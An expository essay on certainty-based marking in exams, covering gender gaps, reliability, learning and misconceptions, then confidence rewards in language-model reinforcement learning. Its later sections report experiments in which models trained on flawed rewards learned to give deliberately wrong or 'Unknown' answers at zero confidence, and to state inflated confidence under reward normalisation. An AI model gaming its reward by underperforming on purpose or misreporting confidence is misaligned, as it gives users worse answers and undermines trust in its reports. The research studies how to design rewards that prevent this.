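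Hirshman and Willén (2024) found further support for the role of beliefs in *Does Increasing the Riskiness of Choices Widen Gender Gaps?*, a study of requests for a second marking at a Norwegian business school. After a reform in 2014, the second examiner no longer saw the original grade. A request became more likely to raise the grade (from 14.7% to 32.2%), but also more likely to lower it (from 0.9% to 11.7%). Men and women both made more requests, but the increase was larger for men, and the gap between them grew by 90%. They concluded that differences in attitudes to risk and loss could not explain this without differences in confidence or beliefs.

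Lower confidence can be more accurate. In an experiment covering six subjects, from mathematics to sport, Bordalo and colleagues found that people greatly overestimated their own ability, but women's estimates were more accurate than men's. A marking scheme that rewards accurate confidence should therefore disadvantage the sex that overestimates itself more. Consistent with this, nearly all the 1995 UCL sessions with serious overconfidence were by men.

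### Why the gap may not appear under CBM

Students lose fewer marks by being cautious under the UCL scheme than under ordinary negative marking, because level 1 has no penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a true/false question gives one mark for a right answer and takes one off for a wrong answer. A student who is 75% sure and leaves it blank gives up half a mark on average, out of a maximum of one. Under the UCL scheme, the same student gives up only a quarter of a mark on average, out of a maximum of three, by choosing level 1 instead of level 2.

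A safe way to show partial knowledge should therefore reduce the effect of caution. In elimination testing, students can do this by earning marks for crossing out options they know are wrong. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* found that, compared with negative marking, this method reduced the percentage of students leaving any question blank by an average of 28%.

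In another trial of elimination testing, however, partial credit did not clearly help women. Bond, Bodger and colleagues (2013), in *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias*, had 136 first-year life science students in Swansea answer the same 25 questions under both negative marking and elimination testing. Men outscored women by 3.8 percentage points under negative marking and 3.7 points under elimination testing. Among 40 second-year students, women scored slightly higher under both methods.

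None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study's title claims too much. With groups this small, the first-year result under negative marking is compatible with anything from women leading by about 1 point to men leading by about 9 points. Every student faced penalties in both formats, so the trial also couldn't show whether penalties themselves create a gap.

Evidence on confidence ratings is scarcer. Hassmen and Hunt (1994), who devised the five-level scheme, compared men and women on questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. According to Bond and colleagues, men scored significantly higher under ordinary marking, but the difference was no longer significant when students also rated their confidence. This is encouraging, although a gap can stop being significant without shrinking much. To show that confidence ratings help women, an experiment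 has to test directly whether the ratings narrow the gap.

*Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy* (Harrison, Ross and Swarthout, 2026) provides newer evidence from the Raven test, a set of picture puzzles that psychologists use to measure reasoning. The researchers paid participants according to their answers and randomly assigned them to versions of the test. Some had to choose one of eight options for each puzzle, while others could spread their confidence over several. Women did much better when they could report their confidence. The researchers concluded that ordinary scoring had made women look less intelligent than they were, and that women handled confidence better than men.

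That conclusion doesn't automatically apply to CBM. A participant who divided their confidence between two options could earn something if either was right, whereas a UCL student reports confidence only in a single chosen answer. Participants also played for money rather than a degree. But the experiment undermines the assumption that asking for confidence must favour men.

Practice may matter as much as the marks. If students had the German attitudes to losses in a CBM exam, the median man would wait until he was about 82% sure before choosing level 2, and the median woman until she was 87% sure. They would be right on well over 80% of their level 2 answers. Most UCL students who had practised were right on between 67% and 80% of theirs, even in exams. Either these students were less loss-averse to begin with, or hundreds of questions with feedback had taught them to treat the marks differently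 from a coin toss for money.

Nobody has separated the effects of practice, feedback and the safe lowest level. A school could do so by adapting Funk and Perrone's design. It would mark a random half of each student's questions with CBM and the other half with number-right scoring, tell students which is which, and compare the gap between women and men on the two halves. Running the trial with beginners and again after a term of practice would show whether any disadvantage fades. Until then, an examiner introducing CBM should compare the percentage of answers that women and men get right at each level after the first practice tests, before the marks count.

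## Deciding what the scores may be used for

Whether the scores are good enough depends on their purpose. A scheme can treat men and women alike and still be a poor basis for awarding a degree. Scores used for grading must rank students consistently, and by what they know. In practice tests, the ranking hardly matters as long as students learn from the tests. A medical school trying to find dangerous misconceptions looks at individual answers more than totals.

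### Measuring consistency

An exam score depends partly on which questions happened to come up and which guesses were lucky. The more reliable a test is, the less these accidents affect the students' ranking. To estimate reliability by the split-half method, the examiner scores the odd and even questions separately and calculates the correlation r between the two scores. If r is close to 1, students who do well on one half also do well on the other. The whole test has twice as many questions as each half, so its reliability is higher, at 2r/(1 + r).

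Odd and even is only one of many ways to split a test. Cronbach's alpha avoids having to choose one. For a test of k questions,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single questions / variance of the total score).

If scores on different questions are uncorrelated, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the variances of the question scores, and alpha is zero. The more the same students tend to do well on every question, the more the totals spread out and the closer alpha comes to 1.

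Gardner-Medwin calculated both measures for the 17 UCL medical exams. Alpha averaged 92.4% for CBM scores and 88.7% for number-right scores. The correlation between scores on odd and even questions was 0.859 for CBM and 0.814 for number-right scoring. By the usual formula for lengthening a test, number-right scoring would need about 39% more questions to match CBM's correlation. In an analysis of six UCL exams, Gardner-Medwin estimated that the random variation in scores was 8.1% as large as the real variation between students under CBM, and 14.6% as large under number-right scoring.

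### Could the extra consistency come from personality?

Higher reliability alone doesn't show that a score measures knowledge better. If an examiner gave bonus marks for neat handwriting, neat students would gain on both halves of the test, so the halves would agree more closely, but the total would be a worse measure of how much physiology students know. Boldness or caution could have the same effect under CBM, because a student who habitually claims too little certainty loses marks on both odd and even questions.

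Gardner-Medwin therefore also used the CBM scores on one half to predict the number-right scores on the other. Caution about certainty levels can't directly change a number-right score, so CBM scores would predict it badly if they mostly measured caution. CBM scores correlated at 0.829 with the number-right scores on the other half, compared with 0.814 for number-right scores. The difference is small, but it is seven times its standard error.

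These figures also give a rough limit on how much personality could matter. If CBM and number-right scores measured the same thing and differed only in how much luck affected them, the correlation between them across the two halves should be √(0.859 × 0.814), or 0.836. The actual figure is 99% of that, so only about 2% of the stable variation in CBM scores comes from something that number-right scores don't measure. That could be personality, or the skill at judging one's own knowledge that CBM is meant to reward.

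This answers the objection well, but not completely. Gardner-Medwin had already re-marked answers at better-fitting certainty levels, which probably removed some of the effect of caution. Both halves also came from the same exam, where the questions were similar and students were equally well prepared for each. The result doesn't show that CBM scores better predict who will still know the material a year later.

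The gain was largest in the bottom third of each class, where examiners decide who fails. In that group, the correlation between halves rose from 0.428 to 0.560, but CBM scores predicted number-right scores on the other half with a correlation of only 0.460. By the same rough calculation, about half of the extra consistency among these students comes from something number-right scores don't measure, compared with a third in the whole class. Examiners should therefore be more careful about using CBM to fail a student than the whole-class figures suggest.

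### Predicting other results

A stricter test is whether the scores predict results from a different exam. *Comparing Confidence-based and Conventional Scoring Methods* (Salehi, Sadighi and Bagheri, 2015) reviews older trials of this kind, which had mixed results. In 1973, Hopkins, Hakstian and Hopkins gave 63 statistics students a multiple-choice test and a short-answer exam on the same material. Confidence scores on the multiple-choice test were slightly more reliable than conventional scores but slightly worse at predicting the short-answer results. The researchers suspected that the extra reliability came from the students' style of answering, as in the handwriting example.

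Ahlgren found the opposite pattern among 320 school physics students in 1969. Confidence scores were no more reliable than ordinary ones, but they better predicted an ordinary retest four months later. One explanation is that students are less certain of facts they have just memorised, so confidence scores give more weight to knowledge that lasts.

Salehi and colleagues ran a trial with 49 students of English grammar at an Iranian university. The students took eight ten-question tests during a semester, marked with penalties of 0, −1 and −4, and then an ordinary final exam. Alpha over all 80 questions was 0.865 for both confidence scores and number-right scores. The correlation with the final exam was 0.854 for confidence scores and 0.833 for number-right scores.

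That difference was far from significant (p = 0.726), but the trial was a weak test. With 49 students, chance could easily hide a gain as small as UCL's. The researchers also compared the two correlations with a formula meant for separate groups, although the same students produced both scores. A method that accounted for this would have been more sensitive. The trial gives no reason to expect a large gain, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

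In a Michigan State University thesis, *Building a Better Test with Confidence (Testing)*, Curran (2012) randomly assigned 189 students to three versions of a word-analogy test with 60 questions. One group chose a single answer. Another spread five points over the five options and earned a fifth of a mark for each point on the correct one. The third group could cross out options, accept them or give them weights from 1 to 10. Reliability (alpha) was 0.761 for the single-answer version, 0.803 for the five-point version and 0.862 for the third version. Only the third version was significantly more reliable than the single-answer version.

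| Trial | Reliability, ordinary scores | Reliability, confidence scores | Result to be predicted | Correlation, ordinary scores | Correlation, confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCL exams | 0.887 | 0.924 | Number right on the other half | 0.814 | 0.829 |
| Hopkins and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.91 | Short-answer exam | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Salehi and colleagues | 0.865 | 0.865 | Final exam | 0.833 | 0.854 |
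| Curran, five points | 0.761 | 0.803 | College grades | 0.237 | 0.385 |
| Curran, five points | 0.761 | 0.803 | ACT admissions test | 0.710 | 0.571 |

Curran's confidence scores were better at predicting college grades and worse at predicting results on the ACT, an American admissions test, but neither difference was significant. With only about 60 students in each group, even large differences could be due to chance.

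The thesis is only indirect evidence about CBM, because neither confidence version had penalties and the five-point version was improper, meaning that students could score higher by misstating their confidence. A student who was 60% sure of one option and 40% sure of another would average 0.6 marks by putting all five points on the first, but only 0.52 by splitting them honestly. The weights in the flexible version did not improve reliability, since alpha stayed at 0.862 when Curran ignored them and divided the mark equally among the options a student had kept. The gain seems to have come from letting students show which options they could rule out, which the UCL scheme doesn't do.

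Curran also timed the tests. Students needed about 14 minutes for the 60 ordinary questions, and in that time they could answer only a little over 40 with either confidence method. At 40 questions, the five-point version had an alpha of 0.747, slightly below that of the full ordinary test, while the flexible version had an alpha of 0.848. An examiner considering CBM should likewise compare tests that take the same time, because adding questions also makes an exam more reliable.

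There is a reasonable case for using CBM to grade long exams taken by well-practised students, as at UCL. The evidence from other settings is too mixed to assume the same gain in short tests or with beginners.

### Effects on learning

Gardner-Medwin introduced CBM to improve how students study, and Gardner-Medwin and Curtin report that students at UCL and Imperial College used it most for online practice. The ratings may help students decide what to revise. Salehi and colleagues cite Cabigon's 1993 finding that after a week people remembered only 25% of the material when they had been "not sure at all" of their correct answer, but 91% when they had been extremely sure. Number-right scoring doesn't alert students to correct answers they were unsure of.

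However, the trials that measured learning found no gain. Hendriks and colleagues studied 389 first-year students at Radboud University in the Netherlands, who worked through thirteen computer modules in a cell biology course. About half used CBM, with the UCL marks, in the module on chromatin, and the rest used it in the next module, on DNA replication. Every student used ordinary practice questions in the other twelve modules. If CBM helped, each group should have done better on exam questions about the topic it had practised with CBM, but there was no significant difference.

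This comparison could have detected only a strong effect. Students used CBM in only one module, and 11 of the 88 exam questions covered the two topics. Most students also worked in pairs or threes, and Hendriks and colleagues suggest that discussing an answer with a neighbour may already make students think about how sure they are. The only measurable change was that conversations with instructors were longer, typically 110 seconds in the CBM sessions and 90 seconds in the others, though students didn't ask for help more often.

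The study's evidence that CBM improved course appreciation is weaker than it sounds. It comes from a survey of 159 students who had all used CBM, so there was no comparison with students who hadn't. Of those who replied, 40% thought CBM had helped them assess themselves, but only 23% expected it to improve their exam score.

In Foster's longer trial in four English schools, classes likewise made about the same progress whether or not they used confidence ratings. Those that did gained on average 0.02 standard deviations less in their ordinary mathematics exams than similar classes that didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 less to 0.19 more.

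Foster also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses explain the same data. The results were 8.48 times as likely if confidence ratings made no difference as under an alternative that allowed a wide range of effects, including large ones. This is strong evidence against a large benefit but weaker evidence against a small one. A gain of 0.19 standard deviations would be well worth the effort of writing one number beside each answer.

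Longer use didn't seem to help. The estimated effect was slightly positive in the schools that used the method for three weeks and for one term, and slightly negative in those that used it for two and three terms. None of these effects differed significantly from zero, and four schools are too few to show a trend. Foster gave teachers a single page of instructions and did not check how often they used the ratings. The marking also rewarded pupils for exaggerating their confidence, so the trial didn't test a proper scheme such as UCL's.

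Teachers' enthusiasm can't replace such evidence. Of the 55 schools that responded to Foster's invitation, only four supplied complete data. The most common reason for not taking part fully was that a school wanted to use the method with a whole year group. At some of these schools, teachers were so sure it would help that they thought it wrong to leave any pupils out. For now, a teacher can reasonably use CBM for the extra feedback, but shouldn't promise higher grades.

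### Finding dangerous misconceptions

A doctor who is unsure of an answer can look it up, but one who is confidently wrong may act on it. *Formative Assessment of Diagnostic Testing in Family Medicine with Comprehensive MCQ* (Herbaux, Dupré and colleagues, 2022) divides answers into four types. A right answer is "mastered" if the student is sure and "weak knowledge" if not. A wrong answer is a "serious mistake" if the student is sure and "ignorance" if not.

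In Lille, 456 final-year medical students answered ten questions that each described a patient. For each question, they chose which diagnostic tests to order from a list of 108 options, then rated their certainty from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. Typical certainty was 90% for right answers and 70% for wrong ones. On the first question, 5.2% of the students, about 24 people, were wrong and completely certain.

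Herbaux and colleagues warn that a confident error counts as a serious mistake only after the examiner has ruled out a badly worded question or an error in the answer key. *The interrelationship between confidence and correctness in a multiple-choice assessment* (Grazziotin-Soares, Blue and colleagues, 2021) combined the correctness and confidence of 29 dental students' answers both to find misconceptions and to check the questions. If the strongest students confidently choose the same "wrong" option, the examiner should check the key before correcting them.

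The signal also depends on honest ratings. In Lille, students could earn up to two bonus points on a score out of 100 for high average certainty on right answers and low average certainty on wrong ones. A student would maximise that bonus by claiming 100% certainty for answers more likely to be right than their average answer, and 0% for the rest. The bonus was probably too small to distort many ratings, but a larger one could make ordinary errors look like firm misconceptions.

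Good judgement on average does not prevent confident errors. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* reports a survey of 206 trainee anaesthetists, who answered 13 questions and marked which answers they were confident about. They got 81% of answers right but were confident in only 64%, so as a group they underrated themselves. Even so, 9.2% of their confident answers were wrong, and half the trainees made at least one confident error.

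Luck alone could produce this result, so it does not show that half of the trainees were dangerously overconfident. Each trainee gave about eight confident answers. If everyone had the same 9.2% chance of error on each, about 54% would make at least one confident error. A single confident error is therefore poor evidence about a trainee's judgement, though it is a good reason to explain the topic to them. The error matters more when it is common across a class, or when acting on it would harm a patient. Because of that risk to patients, the New Zealand exam that Tweed and colleagues studied also took account of how unsafe each wrong answer was.

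Researchers disagree about how hard these errors are to correct. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* describes misconceptions as generally more resistant to teaching than gaps in knowledge. Foster, however, points to experiments on the "hypercorrection effect", in which people corrected errors more easily when they had been confident in them, perhaps because the surprise made the right answer memorable. Both could be true, since a surprising correction may be enough for an isolated fact, while a mistaken idea that supports many other beliefs may need longer teaching. Either way, the teacher first has to know which errors students were sure of.

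### What students will accept

In the Slovenian survey, the most favourable one, large majorities of medical students called CBM fair and useful. But Smrkolj and colleagues received replies from only 49 of the 143 students on the course, and those who volunteered for a revision exam may have liked the idea more than their classmates. The pandemic had also deprived students of other feedback. The "reliability" in the study's title means that scores did not depend on students' supposed learning styles, which is not evidence that CBM ranks students consistently.

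Opinions elsewhere were more divided. At UCL, 67% of students in a 1998 evaluation rated CBM useful or very useful. In the Dutch survey, 43% wanted it in future modules and 33% did not. Smrkolj and colleagues quote a trial by Schoendorfer and Emmett at the University of Queensland, where about 60% of medical students appreciated the benefits but 30% thought considering their certainty was a waste of time. Students seem to like CBM well enough for practice, but many in Ljubljana wanted it only for revision, and several said it would make graded exams more stressful.

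Another problem is that CBM marks can look low. Gardner-Medwin notes in *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* that a student's CBM mark, as a percentage of the maximum, is lower than the percentage of answers they got right. For example, a well-calibrated student whose certainty is spread evenly from 50% to 100% gets 75% of true/false answers right but averages 1.28 marks out of 3, or 43%.

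In its exam analysis, UCL dealt with this by rescaling both scores so that guessing earned 0% and a perfect paper 100%. It then raised the CBM score to the power 0.6 to align the two scales. This student would get about 50% on both. Moodle instead adds a bonus or deduction for certainty to the percentage of right answers. In Ljubljana this left the class average almost unchanged, at 80.4% compared with 79.8%, but many students' rankings changed.

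Rescaling can't remove the most common objection in Ljubljana, that a student with fewer right answers may get a better grade. But if CBM never changed the order of the candidates, it would rank them no better than number-right scoring does.

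## Turning an exam scheme into a training reward

Students who get a bad CBM mark can decide whether to answer differently next time, but in training the marks change the model directly. A language model writes an answer in small pieces, usually words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, so the same question can produce many different answers. In reinforcement learning, a program collects several answers to a question, gives each one a reward and compares each reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the model to make answers like the above-average ones more probable and answers like the others less probable. If each answer includes a stated confidence, training adjusts that too. After many thousands of questions, the model mostly produces the kind of answer that has earned the highest rewards, even if the reward's designer wanted something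 else.

### Why tests without penalties teach guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep producing confident falsehoods because most tests don't deduct marks for them. Some errors arise earlier, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's, so the model has no pattern to learn. The paper's analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model with only this initial training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

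Later training could replace those errors with "I don't know", but under number-right scoring a model that always guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes abstains. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

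This argument shows which behaviour the tests favour, but not how much of the problem they cause. The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer would earn 1 mark, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t). The same ratio of loss to gain sets a threshold of t in CBM, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50% and 9 at 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues cite Indian entrance exams and older versions of the SAT as precedents. Ordinary negative marking on a five-option question, which deducts a quarter of a mark for a wrong answer, corresponds to t = 20%.

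### The UCL marks as a set of bets

The UCL scheme uses the same penalties. Its marking is equivalent to giving a student 1 mark for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then offering two optional bets that the answer is right. The first bet wins 1 mark if the answer is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, which is the penalty for t = 2/3. The second wins 1 or loses 4, which is the penalty for t = 4/5. A student who chooses level 1 takes neither bet, one who chooses level 2 takes only the first, and one who chooses level 3 takes both.

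| Level | Basic mark, right or wrong | Bet at t = 2/3 | Bet at t = 4/5 | Total if right | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 0 | none | none | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 or 0 | 1 or −2 | none | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 or 0 | 1 or −2 | 1 or −4 | 3 | −6 |

Kalai and colleagues would offer one bet per question and state the confidence threshold for taking it. UCL offers two bets, which are the same for every question, and the certainty level a student chooses shows which bets they took.

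More bets make the confidence scale finer. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) considered a bet at every threshold between 0 and 1. A model that states confidence c accepts all the bets with thresholds below c. To stop the penalties growing without limit near 100%, they reduced the stakes so that the bet at threshold t wins 2(1 − t) or loses 2t. In total, the accepted bets earn 2c − c² for a right answer and lose c² for a wrong one. At 70% confidence, the model gains 0.91 or loses 0.49.

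The same numbers come from giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracting the Brier score. So the most common confidence reward for models has the same structure as the UCL marks, but with a continuous range of small bets instead of two large ones.

### When a wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt

The Brier score needs the extra point for a right answer when it is used as a training reward. Without that point, and with the sign reversed so that higher is better, an obviously wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0, the highest possible score, because the confidence matches the outcome exactly. With honestly stated confidence, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right averages −0.25, and one with a 90% chance averages −0.09. Training on the Brier score alone therefore makes useless answers more probable, even on questions the model could have got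 right.

This problem is easy to miss in exams because students usually have other reasons to want to be right, and on a true/false question a student can only be sure of being wrong if they know the right answer. But on an open question, anyone can be sure of being wrong by writing nonsense.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, set out what a reward needs to avoid this. It must be a proper scoring rule, so that honest confidence earns the most for any given answer. It must also meet the best-effort condition, which requires the expected reward for an honest report to rise with the chance of being right. If a right answer with confidence c earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c), then

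p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p)

must rise as p goes from 0 to 1.

For a proper rule, designers only need to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence level. A small increase in the chance of being right raises the expected reward in proportion to the gap between f and g, the rewards for right and wrong answers. That gap is smallest at the lowest confidence level because a right answer earns more as confidence rises and a wrong one earns less.

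Under the UCL marks, deliberate errors never help, because the expected mark always rises with p, the probability of being correct. With the best choice of level, the expected mark is p up to 67%, 4p − 2 from there to 80%, and 9p − 6 above that. It goes from 0 when an error is certain to 3 when success is certain. Without the basic mark, the two bets alone would give an expected mark of zero for every p below 67%. Deliberate errors still wouldn't help, but a model would also gain nothing by trying harder on a difficult question if p stayed below 67%.

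Rewarding correctness and subtracting a Brier penalty also gives a model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose. If the model has a probability p of being right and reports it honestly, it earns an average of p for correctness and loses an average of p(1 − p) on the Brier score, which leaves p². That is 0.25 at 50% and 0.81 at 90%, compared with 0 for a deliberate error reported with 0% confidence. But the incentive to improve is weak when p is low. Raising p from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.19.

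Giving the Brier score too much weight breaks the condition. If it counts double, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A deliberate error earns 0, so it is then better than an honest attempt at a question the model would probably get wrong. If the designer adds the logarithmic score to correctness instead, a deliberate error earns more than an honest attempt whenever p is below about 65%.

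### Training with correctness plus the Brier reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proved that combining a reward for correctness with the Brier reward favours both the answer most likely to be right and an honest confidence in it. They used this combined reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. These questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, which the researchers mixed with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two useful paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

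They measured calibration by sorting the answers into ten bands of stated confidence and comparing each band's average confidence with the percentage of its answers that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Right on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Right on the other sets | Calibration error |
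|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correctness only, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

After training for correctness only, the model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 37 points, the same as the percentage of answers that were wrong. A model that gave 100% confidence for every answer would get the same result. The trained model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error was still smaller than before training, because more of its answers were right. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse. This supports the view that rewarding correctness alone encourages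 overconfidence, at least for this model.

The Brier reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a separate run on mathematics, it reduced the error from 26 points to 10. The second model in the table came close to the Brier-trained model on both measures of calibration, but it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones outside HotpotQA. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it assigned higher confidence to the right one 58% of the time, compared with 68% for the Brier-trained model. Using it also requires running two models instead of one.

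A single confidence figure doesn't show what the model's second choice was. Shuford and Brown avoided this limitation by asking for a report on every option. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. In a test of medical diagnosis, one response listing three diagnoses included more correct ones than three separate responses from a model trained to give one. But the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

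### What happened under faulty rewards

Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to answer wrongly on purpose when the reward favours doing so. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B), a smaller model, separately on two sets of mathematics questions, BigMath and DeepMath, and on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

| Reward | Deliberate errors pay when the chance of being right is | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
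|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 32% | 42% | 63% | 21% |
| Brier only | below 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | below 65% | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | below 50% | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness plus Brier | never | 31% | 40% | 63% | 20% |

With the Brier reward alone, the model almost completely stopped giving right answers. When the Brier score counted double, accuracy on HotpotQA halved for hard questions but fell by only about a sixth for easy ones. The theory predicts this pattern if the model gives up mainly on questions it is unlikely to get right. Some of the responses in which it gave up read "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, the model gave up on easy questions as well.

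On BigMath, the same double-weighted reward had almost no effect, although the model got only a third of the hard questions right and would have earned more on many of them by giving up. This may be because training can reinforce only the answers the model produces. If every sampled answer is a real attempt, the model never receives the higher reward for giving up. Students and teachers overlooked faults in confidence marks for years in much the same way. Developers therefore can't conclude from one successful run that a reward is sound.

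A logarithmic reward with about a fifth of the weight caused no visible loss of accuracy. It meets the best-effort condition as long as the stated confidence is above about 0.5%, which a designer can guarantee by cutting off the ends of the scale. Tan and colleagues point out that Shuford, Albert and Massengill described a truncated logarithmic rule in 1966.

### Rewards that lean towards caution or boldness

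Many rewards meet both conditions but treat small errors in confidence differently. Correctness plus the Brier reward penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Under this reward, a model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.13 less on average by claiming 90% confidence than by claiming 70%, but only 0.05 less by claiming 50%, so the reward favours erring towards underconfidence. Apart from a small constant, this is the scheme Karlsson and Lunander tried on their statistics students.

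Other rewards in the experiment did the opposite, penalizing overconfidence less than underconfidence. The trained models' overconfidence mostly followed the expected order. Rewarding only correctness produced the most, and these bold rewards produced more than the cautious ones. The exception was Qwen 3 (4B) on DeepMath, where many badly formatted responses distorted the results.

A cautious reward can also reduce accuracy. Qwen 2.5 trained with the c + ln(1 − c) reward got 29% of the hard DeepMath questions and 33% of the easy ones right, compared with 42% and 53% when trained for correctness only. This reward meets the best-effort condition, since a model never gains from deliberate errors, but that doesn't guarantee that the model will learn as much. Part of the reason may be that the incentive to improve is weak. Going from no chance of being right to a 50% chance adds 0.5 to the expected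 reward for correctness only, 0.25 with the Brier reward and about 0.15 with c + ln(1 − c).

### How the training method can distort the marks

A sound reward can still produce dishonest confidence if the training program alters it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, takes a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This division, called normalisation, gives the rewards for every question the same spread.

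Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model produces two forecasts, 60% and 80%. If the event happens, the 80% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.12. If it doesn't, the 60% forecast is better by 0.28. These differences cancel out on average, since 0.7 × 0.12 equals 0.3 × 0.28, so training favours neither forecast. Normalisation makes the two gaps equal. The 80% forecast then scores better seven times out of ten and worse by the same amount only three times, so training pushes the model towards 80% and, by the same reasoning, from 80% towards 99%.

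*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found this pattern in experiments with the logarithmic score. In a simulation with known true chances, normalisation drove every forecast to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values allowed. Bereket and Leskovec also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 29 points with normalisation and 4 without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

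Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *AlphaBet* that normalisation divides each outcome's true probability by the spread of the rewards under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With the spreads in the example above, the model would earn the most by reporting about 84% instead of 70%. With more than two outcomes, the distortion may flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another, so normalisation doesn't always cause overconfidence. When the researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast news events, normalisation made the forecasts too extreme under both the Brier and logarithmic rewards. Again, it didn't significantly change how often the top forecast was right.

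In forecasting, every response in the group is scored against the same outcome. When a model answers questions, some responses may be right and others wrong, and normalisation causes a different problem. Suppose a group has two right answers and two wrong ones. Under the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, a right answer gets 1, and a wrong answer gets −1 at a threshold of 50% and −9 at a threshold of 90%. After normalisation, the rewards are 1 and −1 at both thresholds, so the larger penalty has disappeared.

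This probably explains an earlier failure. Wu and colleagues had trained a model on mathematics questions that each stated a randomly chosen threshold. The model refused to answer about equally often at every threshold, and sometimes refused even at a threshold of zero. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning so many thresholds at once. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the failure and then removed the division by the standard deviation. Across eight benchmarks, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model declined 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and 49% at 90%. When the division was put back, the threshold again had almost no effect on how often the model declined.

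Without normalisation, high thresholds again needed very large penalties, as they do in exams, so questions with thresholds near 90% could dominate the training and make it unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiplied all the rewards for a question by a factor that was smaller for higher thresholds, which leaves the best decision unchanged. They phased in this scaling because the model had trouble telling the thresholds apart when it was applied in full from the start.

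For comparison, they also trained models with correctness plus the Brier reward. One of these stated its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points, although its instructions allowed finer figures. The model trained on thresholds responded to differences of a single percentage point on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. So offering a model different bets can be an easier way to get fine distinctions than asking it for a number.

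Other researchers have found that normalisation makes training more stable or efficient, so developers have reasons to keep it. But the evidence against using it with confidence rewards is strong. Tan and colleagues left normalisation out of their experiments, so it can't explain the deliberate errors they found.

### Calibration outside the training data

A confidence reward is much more useful if its effects carry over to questions unlike those in training. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a reward for correctness plus the Brier reward, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Training reduced its calibration error from 82 points to 46. They noted that this result was similar to that of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and described calibration as a skill that transfers between subjects.

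An error of 46 points is still very large. The model got only 6% of the SimpleQA questions right, so its average stated confidence must have been around 50%. In mathematics, its calibration error was 3 points on the 2024 AIME, where it got 76% right, and 18 points on a harder set, where it got 40% right. Its stated confidence didn't fall as fast as its accuracy. Some judgement did carry over to SimpleQA, where the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 70% of the time, up from 56% before training.

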